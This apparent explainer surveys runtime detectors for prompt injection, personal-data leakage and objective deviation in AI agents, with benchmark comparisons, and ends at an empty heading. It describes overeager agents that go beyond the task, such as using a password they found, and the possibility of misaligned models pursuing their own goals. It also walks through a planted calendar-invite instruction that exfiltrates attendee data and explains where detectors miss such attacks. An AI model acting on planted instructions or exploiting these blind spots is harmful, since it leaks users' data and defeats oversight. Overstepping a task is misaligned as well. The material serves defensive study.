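# Runtime detection of prompt injection, personal-data leakage and agent objective deviation in deployed AI systems

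## What do runtime detectors look for in an AI agent, and where do they look?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, calling tools such as a calendar or a web browser and reading what they return, until the task is finished. Runtime detectors are programs, often AI models themselves, that monitor an agent while it works. Each one scores a piece of text, an action or the full record of the agent's steps (its trajectory), and flags it when the score passes a set limit.

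Detectors for agents look for three main things. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Personal-data leakage occurs when information about a particular person reaches someone who should not have it. Objective deviation occurs when the agent acts outside its assigned task. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building agents, lists all three as separate risks, called "indirect attacks", "personally identifiable information" and "task adherence".

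### The agent loop

Suppose a user tells an office assistant to move Thursday's design review to Friday.

1. The request reaches the model, along with standing instructions from the developer.
2. The model reasons about what to do next, sometimes in writing.
3. It writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments. Here it is a calendar search for "design review". The model only produces text, and the software around it (the harness) carries out the call.
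4. The tool output comes back: a calendar record with a time, a list of attendees and a description. The harness adds this record to the text that the model reads next.
5. The model goes back to step 2, calls the calendar again to change the date, and finally replies that the meeting is now on Friday.

The search in step 3 changes nothing, but the call that moves the meeting changes the calendar. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of tool a retrieval tool and the second an execution tool. Hostile text gets in through retrieval tools, and most of the damage happens when the agent uses execution tools.

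A detector can run at any point in this loop. Foundry offers four places: the user's input, the tool call before it runs, the tool's response before the agent reads it, and the final output. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for such checks, has eight, adding the start and end of a session and the moments just before and after each call to the model. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists seven and gives the most emphasis to the moment when the agent forms its plan. A check there can evaluate all the intended steps together, but most current agent software has no clear place to attach one. Checks are more often placed just before the tool call runs, which is the last point at which they can stop an action rather than undo it.

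A detector's position limits what it can observe. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists fifteen routes by which an agent's decisions can take effect and compares them with eight common arrangements of controls. A gateway between the agent and its tool servers reads the full content of every call that passes through it. But an agent that can run code may also open a network connection directly or start a background process that outlives the call, and a simple gateway checks neither. A monitor in the core of the operating system sees nearly everything the agent's processes do, but not the content they carry. By this analysis, five of the fifteen routes escape every arrangement except the one in the operating system. The test workload exercised only four routes, and much of the comparison therefore rests on reasoning about the designs.

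Agent frameworks also leave gaps in coverage. In OpenAI's agent-building kit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer, according to the kit's documentation, *Guardrails and human review*. A developer who wants to check every tool call has to attach the check to each tool.

### The three targets

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies prompt injection by who the attacker is. In a direct injection, the system's own user types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in a document, web page or other resource that the model will read, often harming the user. The boundary is a little unclear because Kim and colleagues also call an injection direct when an attacker slips text into an otherwise harmless user message, so a user who pastes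 in a stranger's text could set off a direct injection without knowing it.

No defense completely prevents prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing it to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, so it has no such boundary to enforce. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, still called the problem unsolved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

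The case for detection is modest. It lowers the risk and is easy to add, since a detector needs no change to the agent or the model, as Liu (2026) notes in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Some stronger defences redesign the agent so that untrusted text can never steer its plan. They rule out whole classes of attack but make the agent somewhat less capable. One such system, CaMeL, completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% without that protection. David C gives hard limits on what the system can do priority over any filter, but still tells operators to log inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers will probably need several attempts, and the failed ones may expose them.

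The presence of personal data is weak evidence of a leak, because agents need such data for ordinary work. An assistant cannot move a meeting without reading who is coming. Kim and colleagues identify three ways personal data gets out of an agent, which are tool outputs, logs, and attacks built to extract it. A detector therefore has to consider where the data goes, and often what happened earlier in the session. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives the standard case, in which an agent reads an internal document and then sends a message to an outside recipient. Each action is permitted, but the sequence is a leak, so a check that looks at one call at a time will miss it. Microsoft makes a similar complaint in its Agent Control Specification, which says that classifiers often receive an isolated piece of text without information about which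 tool is about to run or what the agent has already read.

Objective deviation is a mismatch between what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. Microsoft's Task Adherence feature reports whether there is a mismatch and, if there is, gives a reason. In an example from its documentation, a user asks to see recent calendar events and the agent prepares to clear them. In a less clear example, the user asks the agent to write an email to a client about a missed deadline, and the agent writes it and prepares to send it. The user didn't ask the agent to send the email, though many users might have meant that.

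### Why agents do dangerous things

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the automatic checks in the company's coding agent, gives four causes of dangerous actions. An overeager agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find. An agent may also make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy, or follow a planted instruction. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said when it published the post that it had not seen this in practice.

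Gradual drift also belongs on this list. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier results and accumulated context can slowly distort a model's outputs over many steps. The paper treats this as a kind of attack, but an agent could also drift without an attacker. In both cases, each step may look acceptable on its own.

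Different causes leave different traces for a detector. One that only reads incoming text can find the hostile text in an injection, but there is none to find when an agent is merely overeager. An overeager agent's actions look like sensible problem-solving carried one step too far. A detector that judges actions can ignore the cause. Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases, although it tuned its classifier mainly on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because those were the examples it had.

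### One calendar entry, three detectors

In an otherwise identical version of the design review, someone outside the company wrote the event's description and included an instruction for the assistant to email the attendee list to an outside address.

The injection detector scans the calendar record before the agent reads it. Along with a time and some names, the record contains a sentence giving orders to an assistant, which is odd for a calendar entry. The personal-data detector finds names and email addresses in the same record, where they belong, and again in the outgoing email, which is addressed to a stranger. The deviation detector compares the user's request to move a meeting with the email to an unknown address and finds that they don't match. It can do this without access to the planted sentence. Anthropic deliberately hides tool outputs from its action classifier so that hostile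 text can't influence it.

So one incident can trigger all three detectors or only some of them. If the agent reads the planted sentence and ignores it, the injection detector should still flag the record, but there is nothing for the other two to detect. If there is no planted sentence and an overeager agent sends the list to the meeting venue because that seemed useful, the injection detector does not fire, but the other two may.

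The same attack can also set off none of the detectors. The planted sentence may read like ordinary office housekeeping. The personal-data detector may look for bank details and ID numbers but not work addresses. The user's request may be vague, such as "sort out the design review with everyone", which makes an email about attendees look like part of the job. Anthropic found this last weakness in its own classifier. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission when it did not cover the action.

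SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes a similar real case, in which the security firm Miggo got Google's assistant to leak details of private meetings by planting instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. The user only had to ask about their schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of the meetings into a new calendar event that the attacker could read, and gave the user a harmless answer. Miggo stressed that the planted text was plausible as a user request. The data left through a calendar event, so a check on outgoing email would have missed it. Google has since fixed the flaw.

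### What happens after a flag

The mildest response to a flag is to log it and let the agent continue. This protects nobody at the time, but it shows the operator what the detector would have done.

The system can also warn the agent. When Anthropic's injection detector finds something suspicious in a tool output, it passes the output to the agent with a warning to distrust it and return to what the user wanted. In the example, the assistant could still move the meeting. Another partial measure is redaction, where the system removes the attendees' addresses or replaces them with placeholders before the message is sent.

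Some systems disrupt the agent's task more than others when they block something. In the set-up that Liu studies, the system either drops a flagged tool output or stops and asks a person, and Liu counts the task as lost in both cases. Anthropic instead blocks the single action, tells the agent why, and lets it look for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user.

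Asking a person to approve an action may be the safest choice when the action is rare and serious. OpenAI's kit supports this by pausing the run before the tool call and saving its state, so that someone can approve or reject the action later. But people tire of being asked. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and, over time, stop paying close attention to what they approve.

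The timing of a check also matters, because some actions can't be undone. OpenAI lets developers run an input check in parallel with the agent to save time, so the agent may already be working when the check flags a problem. That delay is acceptable if the agent is only searching a calendar, but not if it has already sent an email.

### How to count a detector's mistakes

Most detectors produce a score and flag cases that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful cases that it misses, and the detection rate is one minus the FNR.

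Anthropic tested its action classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees and on 52 overeager actions from real sessions. Its published percentages, turned back into approximate counts and with all 10,000 calls taken as harmless, look like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 43 | 9 | 52 |
| Harmless actions | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The FNR is 9 out of 52, or 17%, so the detection rate is 83%. The FPR is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 43 out of 83, or 52%, so nearly half the flags are wrong despite the low FPR. The 52% doesn't measure precision in daily use of Claude Code, because Anthropic collected the dangerous and harmless actions separately. Precision is lower where dangerous actions are rarer than in this table.

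A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. The two stages of Anthropic's classifier show the same tradeoff. The fast first stage, which is instructed to block when in doubt, misses only 6.6% of overeager actions but flags 8.5% of harmless calls, or about 850 in every 10,000. The slower second stage re-examines the flagged calls and clears most of the harmless ones, but also some of the dangerous ones.

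AUROC is a way to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

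This number can make a detector look better than it is, because it includes performance at thresholds that are impractical to use. In Liu's example, PIGuard, an injection detector often used in comparisons, gives a banking tool's harmless message "Password updated." a score of 1.00, the top of its scale, so raising the threshold will hardly help. Since harmless tool outputs far outnumber injected ones, Liu reports detection at 1% FPR, the share of injections caught when the detector flags 1% of harmless outputs. This still slightly overstates performance, because Liu sets the threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the test, while an operator has to choose one before the traffic arrives.

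## How do detectors recognise a prompt injection?

Tool outputs often contain harmless instructions, so a detector must distinguish them from malicious ones. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker and gets back advice such as "simplify complex sentences". The assistant should follow this advice, even though it is an instruction from outside.

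The calendar record for the design review can pose the same difficulty if its description also contains a useful sentence asking whoever changes the time to update the room booking. A good detector would flag the record when it contains the planted sentence about emailing the attendee list, and pass the same record without that sentence.

Some detectors use only the text. Others also use the user's request, a language model's internal numbers, or a second run of the agent.

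### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and the open detector PIGuard are small language models. Their developers fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further on labelled examples, to estimate the probability that a text contains an injection. Liu ran Prompt Guard 2 in four steps:

1. The software splits the tool output into tokens (words or parts of words) and cuts it into windows of 512 tokens, roughly 400 English words each.
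2. The model gives each window a score between 0 and 1.
3. The software takes the highest window score as the score of the whole output.
4. It flags the output if that score is above a threshold, by default 0.5.

Using the highest window score keeps the harmless text on a long page from diluting the score of one hostile paragraph, but it also gives long pages more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless window independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a page of ten windows would have a chance of nearly 10%. Cutting the text at fixed points can also split an instruction in two. Sheltron, a detector released in 2026, reduces that risk by using overlapping windows. PIGuard also reads up to 512 tokens, but Liu truncated longer inputs, so PIGuard never processed instructions past that point.

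The calendar record fits into one window. The classifier doesn't receive the user's request, so it can distinguish the planted sentence from the one about the room only by its wording. The planted sentence will probably get a high score only if it resembles the attacks in the training data. In tests by Jia and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost no harmless tool outputs but missed at least 70% of the injected ones in each of eight domains.

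Classifiers can also flag harmless text because of a single word. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes detectors that do this with "ignore" and "cancel", though "cancel" is an ordinary word in a calendar. To reduce these errors, InjecGuard, a classifier whose scores Liu found to be identical to PIGuard's, was trained on harmless examples generated around such words. Its developers also published NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless texts that look suspicious.

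Hashmi and colleagues tried a similar remedy on their own much simpler classifier, which weighs words and pairs of words. It flagged 65.2% of the harmless texts in NotInject at first, and 0.6% after they added texts from NotInject to its training data. On BIPIA, a benchmark of injected emails, tables and code, its F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73. But the new training texts and the test texts came from the same small collection, so the gain on other harmless text is probably smaller.

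Classifiers take the least compute to run of any detector. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model has 279 million parameters, processes each window of input in one pass, and generates no text.

### Task-aware judges

A general-purpose language model can take the user's request into account. Liu gave two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the request and the first 6,000 characters of a tool output. Liu asked each model for a one-word answer on whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for.

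Liu did not use the word itself. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities give a finer score:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The operator can choose a threshold for this score, as with a classifier. Hashmi and colleagues instead asked GPT-4.1 mini to write out a probability, and had to adjust their thresholds when several texts received the same number.

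In the calendar record, the planted sentence clearly doesn't fit the user's request. The room booking is harder to classify, because the user didn't mention it either. Liu's prompt includes an instruction not to flag "ordinary requests between people", which should exempt the room booking but could also exempt a planted sentence that looks like a note to a colleague.

A judge's errors may depend on the question in its prompt. At a 1% false-positive rate, Liu's judges caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in two agent benchmarks. But on BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught only 1% of the injections meant to change how the assistant answers the user's own question. This may be because Liu prompted the judges to look for unrequested actions and tasks, and a distorted answer is not obviously either. Liu didn't try other wordings, so this explanation is untested.

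Each check costs one pass through a model of seven or eight billion parameters, plus a single token of output.

### Activation probes

An activation probe measures what a text does to a language model's internal state. As the model reads, it represents each token by a long list of numbers at every one of its layers. These numbers are its activations. In an early version of the method, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, took two readings from the same model and compared them:

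1. The model reads the user's request, inside a template that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out. The software records the activations at the last token. Call this list u.
2. The model reads the request again, now followed by the outside text, in the same template. The software records the list v.
3. The software subtracts the first list from the second.
4. The probe turns the difference into a score:

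score = σ(w · (v − u) + b)

The vector w is a list of weights, one for each number in the difference. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the w and b that best separate clean texts from injected ones, without changing the language model.

The subtraction is useful because different user requests, such as moving a meeting or translating a letter, leave the model in quite different states, and the probe has to isolate what the outside text added. A new task in that text should shift the state differently from a time and a list of attendees.

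One experiment suggests that the probe responds to instructions and not just to a change of topic. Abdelnabi and colleagues inserted the same questions into a text in two forms, as orders to the model and as a natural part of the prose, with phrases such as "you may be wondering". In Phi-3 3.8B, a small Microsoft model, a probe on an early layer barely distinguished the two forms (AUROC 0.58), while a probe on a deeper layer separated them almost perfectly (0.997).

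The best probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models in the study, although their training data contained no attacks, only ordinary tasks inserted into paragraphs of text. On a private set of about 13,000 harder examples, which included long documents, code and several languages, the AUROC fell to 0.934. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. These results are dated, since the models are from the generation of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. AUROC also doesn't measure the detection rate at a low false-positive rate.

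Each check takes two passes through the model, the first one short, and generates no text. The method needs the user's request and access to the model's internals, so operators cannot apply it to a closed model they rent. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running a separate open model as a stand-in, but they did not test this.

These probes raise false alarms on helpful instructions by design. Abdelnabi and colleagues treat any instruction in outside text as a violation, even a harmless one, because they want a strict boundary between data and commands. By that standard, the sentence about the room booking should also raise the score. When Jia and colleagues tested a probe of this type on tool outputs that included helpful instructions, it flagged up to 37% of the harmless outputs, depending on the domain, and missed between 10% and 39% of the injected ones. Such probes may also be worse at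 detecting long injections. Some of the longest ones in the 2024 study produced a smaller shift than short ones, possibly because a short order stands out more from the surrounding text.

### Known-answer tests and DataSentinel

A known-answer test detects injections by exploiting a language model's susceptibility to them. The detector generates a random string, the secret key, and tells a separate detection model to repeat it while ignoring the tool output that follows. If the reply contains the key, the output passes. If the key is missing, something in the output has probably diverted the model, so the detector flags it.

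The test of whether a model still repeats a key after reading the input dates from 2022. It is unreliable with an ordinary language model, which may resist an injection and repeat the key anyway, or lose the key for some other reason. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured false-positive rates of up to 10% for the original test and found that it missed up to 21% of the injections from a computer-optimised attack.

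DataSentinel fine-tunes the detection model so that injections divert it more easily. The training is a contest with a simulated attacker. Let L(x) measure how unlikely the detection model is to repeat the key when text x follows. Good detection requires a low L for clean text and a high L for injected text. The attacker needs a low L for injected text, but the injection must still work on the agent's own model. Let A(x) measure how far that model is from doing what the attacker wants. The training then alternates between two steps:

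- The simulated attacker changes the injected texts to maximise −L(x) − α · A(x).
- The developer's software adjusts the detection model to minimise −(average L of the injected texts) + β · (average L of the clean texts).

The constants α and β set the balance within each step, and both were 1 in the main experiments. The name minimax comes from one side maximising while the other minimises. Three rounds were enough, and training took about three hours on one graphics card, which cost $0.90 to rent.

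DataSentinel had a false-positive rate of at most 1% and missed at most 7% of existing attacks in tests on seven kinds of text-processing task, such as summarising and spam detection. None of these tasks involved an agent with tools. A check took 1.6 seconds with a seven-billion-parameter detection model, while the application's own model took 15.3 seconds to do its task. A one-billion-parameter version of the detector took 0.7 seconds and was nearly as accurate.

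In the calendar example, the detection model receives the instruction to repeat the key, followed by the record. It has no email tool, so if the planted sentence diverts it, it only fails to repeat the key. The method uses only the text, not the user's request, so the sentence about the room booking could divert the model too. In tests by Jia and colleagues, DataSentinel flagged nearly half of the harmless tool outputs in two domains, but no more than 6% in the other six.

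DataSentinel missed attacks most often when they contained no separate instruction. Liu and colleagues tested it against an attack they had adapted to the detector. It missed at most 6% of these injections for most assigned tasks, but 87% when the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge the sentiment of a text. In that case the attacker can alter the data until the model gives the wrong answer, without adding a new task that would divert the detection model. A calendar record with a false date that leads the assistant to move the wrong meeting would be a similar case.

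### Running the agent twice

Another way to find an injection is to take the user's request away and see whether the agent still does the same thing. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the planted text and hardly at all on what the user wanted. MELON works as follows:

1. The agent's model proposes its next tool calls as usual, and the software holds them back.
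2. In parallel, the same model receives all the tool outputs so far, but a neutral request replaces the user's. It asks for a summary of the content and tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds there.
3. MELON stores every tool call from this masked run.
4. It converts each proposed call and each stored call into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the cosine similarity of each pair: (a · b) / (|a| |b|). Calls with nearly the same meaning score close to 1.
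5. If any pair scores above 0.8, MELON stops the agent before the proposed call runs.

MELON stores the masked run's calls so that it can match them with calls the assistant makes later. The assistant may move the meeting before emailing the attendee list, whereas the masked run has no meeting to move and attempts the email at once. For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, so two differently worded messages to the same stranger still match.

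If the assistant ignores the planted sentence and only moves the meeting, its call doesn't match any made under the neutral request, and MELON lets the task continue. A detector that screens the record would have interrupted it. But the neutral request tells the model to follow all instructions, including the one about the room booking. If the assistant handling the real request also updates the booking, the two booking calls match and MELON stops a harmless task.

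In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the average success rate of four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. Without any attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80.4% to 68.0%, and the false-positive rate was 9.28%, or nine tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks rather than errors, but a user who wrote the to-do list would probably consider the detection an error.

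MELON misses attacks that need no tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past it, and 73% of them used the agent's written reply, for example to persuade the user to make an expensive purchase.

The masked run roughly doubles the number of model calls but adds little delay because it happens in parallel. MELON needs the complete record of the agent's run but no training and no access to the model's internals.

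Zhu and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee for a version that averages the results of n different neutral requests. If harmless actions have an average similarity of μ, below the threshold θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²). With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 neutral requests, that is about 0.0003. A similar bound applies to missed attacks. But both bounds assume that the 100 results are independent, which is doubtful when one model reads the same tool outputs 100 times. Using 100 neutral requests would also require 100 extra runs at every step.

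### Tracing an action back to its text

After many steps, an agent may have read far more text than a detector can handle well. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the action the agent is about to take and searches for the passages that led to it.

The search relies on attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. An open model reads the user's request, the tool outputs and the proposed action. The software averages the attention that each token in the tool outputs receives from the tokens of the action. It then finds the ten-token stretch with the highest average and keeps it, along with the 150 tokens before and the 50 after. It repeats this until it has three separate passages, 630 tokens in all.

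A second language model, the monitor, then receives these passages with a summary of the request, the proposed action and written rules for what counts as an injection. It writes a short explanation, answers yes or no, and copies out the injected instruction if it found one. Operators can read the explanation and change the rules, which they can't do with a detector that outputs only a score.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of attacks from 22% to at most 1%, while the share of completed tasks fell only from 73% to 71%. The tracing step contributed little to this, as the results were almost the same when Wang and colleagues left it out and gave the monitor the full text. It helped more on long programming files, where it lowered the success rate of one attack from 10% to 3%.

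A check takes 8.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions. The method also works for agents built on closed models, because a separate open model can do the tracing.

The calendar record is too short for the tracing to matter. If all the tool outputs together have fewer than 630 tokens, AgentWatcher passes on all of their text to be checked against the rules. Several rules apply to the planted sentence, such as the one against requests that go beyond the user's task. Another rule exempts instructions that are necessary for the task, which might cover the room booking.

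The rule exempting text from a source that the user named could cause trouble. Under this rule, if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor should not treat instructions in that email as an injection. Here the user named Thursday's design review, and the planted sentence is in that event's description, so a literal reading of the rule would let it through. The monitor weighs the rules together and may still flag the sentence, but exempting a whole source also exempts anything a stranger has managed to write there.

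### Separating helpful instructions from hostile ones

AlignSentinel is the most direct attempt to solve the room-booking problem. It sorts tool outputs into three classes: those with an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, those with an instruction that serves it, and those with no instruction. It treats only the first class as an injection.

Like AgentWatcher, it uses attention, but it measures attention from the tool output to the user's request. It pairs each token in the output with each token in the request and collects the pair's attention weights from every attention unit in the model. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention units per layer gives a list of 1,024 weights for each pair. The simpler variant averages these lists over all pairs and passes the result to a small neural network, which outputs a probability for each class. The more accurate variant runs each list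 through the first part of the network before averaging, which preserves patterns that appear in only a few pairs.

Jia and colleagues found that a model's attention to the user's request is weaker from text that contains a conflicting instruction than from other text. In the calendar record, attention to "move Thursday's design review" should be stronger from the words about updating the room when the time changes than from the words about emailing a list of names.

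The benchmark covers eight domains with ten agents each, and the test agents were not in the detector's training data. For tool outputs, both error rates were 1% or less in the results by domain. The averages reported elsewhere in the paper are slightly worse, with the more accurate variant missing 2% to 3% of injections. When trained on four domains and tested on the other four, that variant still missed only about 1% with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model. Most of its mistakes were harmless confusions between helpful instructions and plain information.

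GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, so similar wording in the two sets may have made the test easier. The more accurate variant also made almost no errors on the tool-use part of IHEval, a benchmark from another group, which is better evidence of its accuracy.

The method requires the user's request and access to an open model's internals. Most of its computation is a pass through that model, but the number of token pairs grows quickly with length. A 500-token tool output and a 40-token request already make 20,000 pairs.

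The design is most likely to fail when a hostile instruction appears to serve the task. For example, a user might ask the assistant only to move a meeting, and a planted sentence might ask it to send the new time and the attendee list to an outside address, supposedly so that someone there can inform everyone. Because the user didn't say who should be told, the planted sentence does not plainly contradict the request.

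## How well do injection detectors work on what agents read?

The published error rates of DataSentinel, MELON and AlignSentinel come from their own developers' tests. Operators often use public benchmarks to compare detectors. In 2025 Mozilla.ai compared nine open detectors on emails and tables from one such benchmark and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively.

In October 2026 Liu examined whether such scores predict how a detector performs inside an agent. Liu compared fifteen downloadable detectors and the two task-aware judges, Qwen and Llama. PIGuard came first on the benchmark Mozilla.ai had used. But when Liu set its threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare, PIGuard missed almost every injection in the tool outputs of AgentDojo and nearly half of those in a second agent benchmark, τ-bench.

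### The three benchmarks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and gives agents 97 user tasks to carry out in them. Each of its 629 security tests pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to email a security code to a stranger. The tools return results in YAML, a text format that puts a field name in front of each value. Every task comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves it.

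τ-bench covers customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had a language model play the customer while the agent looked up records and followed the company's rules. Liu used its retail and airline tasks, whose tools return JSON, another structured format. τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu had to add some.

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced BIPIA, a collection of outside content with malicious instructions embedded in it. BIPIA does not include an agent. Liu used its emails, tables and programming answers, which are closer to ordinary documents than to the records and short confirmations that agents mostly read.

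### Replaying the correct tool calls

To count false alarms, a tester needs tool outputs that are certain to be harmless. Liu got them by replaying each task's correct tool calls without any language model:

1. The software loads the simulated environment without an attack, makes the correct calls and saves each output exactly as the agent would receive it.
2. It inserts an attack wherever an outsider could have written text, and makes the same calls again.
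3. It compares the two outputs of each call. If they differ, the second one contains the attack. If they are identical, the output is harmless.

For the design review, this would mean running the same calendar search twice, once with the normal event description and once with the planted sentence.

Liu adopted the comparison in step 3 after a simpler method failed. The earlier method searched each output for the text of the attack, but YAML splits long text across lines, so the search missed every output that contained one common attack. Those outputs were counted as harmless, so a detector that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

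The replay produced 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. For the τ-bench attacks, Liu took 62 instructions from InjecAgent, a separate collection of attacks on agents, and added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write.

### False alarms and missed injections

These are the results for seven of the detectors and both judges. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, and the detection columns use the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on that benchmark.

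| | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
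| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen judge | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

ProtectAI v2, a widely used open classifier from 2024, flags 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo. This would stop 69.1% of the tasks, because a task involves three or four tool outputs on average and a flag on any one of them is enough to lose the task. On τ-bench, it flags 66.9% of harmless outputs. Testing it on ordinary text would not reveal this problem, since it flags only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails.

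Liu found that detectors rank in a similar order by false-alarm rate on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Kendall's rank correlation between the two orders is 0.67, where 1 means complete agreement and about 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

Detection rates are much less predictable. The correlation between detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo is 0.01, and between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, it is only 0.28. Prismor catches 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron catches 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, the 0.28 could be due to chance, but the true correlation could also be moderate.

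The AgentDojo detection figures are also less precise than they look. Liu used three attack templates, and the published counts imply that the 585 harmless outputs in that comparison are 195 outputs counted three times. A 1% limit on false alarms therefore allows only one or two distinct ones, and a single odd output can move the threshold a long way. This is probably why the Llama judge's 55.3% has a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 75%. The gap between PIGuard's 2.1% and Horizon-Labs' 82.2% is far too large for this imprecision to explain.

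### What the detectors learned from

Liu's explanation is that a detector works on inputs with the same form as its training examples. The evidence comes mainly from two detectors whose developers published enough information to check the explanation.

PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including complete emails and tables with attacks inserted. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu's score of 95.1% uses only the test half, and none of those attacks appear in PIGuard's training data, so PIGuard hadn't memorised them. But both halves come from the same source and are inserted into the same kinds of documents, and PIGuard's training data also includes 31% of BIPIA's clean emails.

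InjecAgent provides a more direct test because PIGuard's training data included 53 of its 62 attacks, though only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other attacks. Only nine attacks were absent from the training data, so the small difference means little. Still, there is no sign that training on an attack helped PIGuard detect it in a new setting.

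The developers of Horizon-Labs, by contrast, trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses. It led on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks in the five relevant training datasets. The search could only find exact copies, so it may have missed paraphrases.

The form of the training data is probably only part of the explanation. Meta's documentation for Prompt Guard 2 doesn't mention training on agent inputs, but both versions of the detector caught more than half of the injections on each agent benchmark with almost no false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 did worse in tests by Jia and colleagues, missing at least 70% of injections in every domain. The two studies used different attacks and possibly different thresholds, so it is hard to say which result an operator should expect.

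### Why markup sets detectors off

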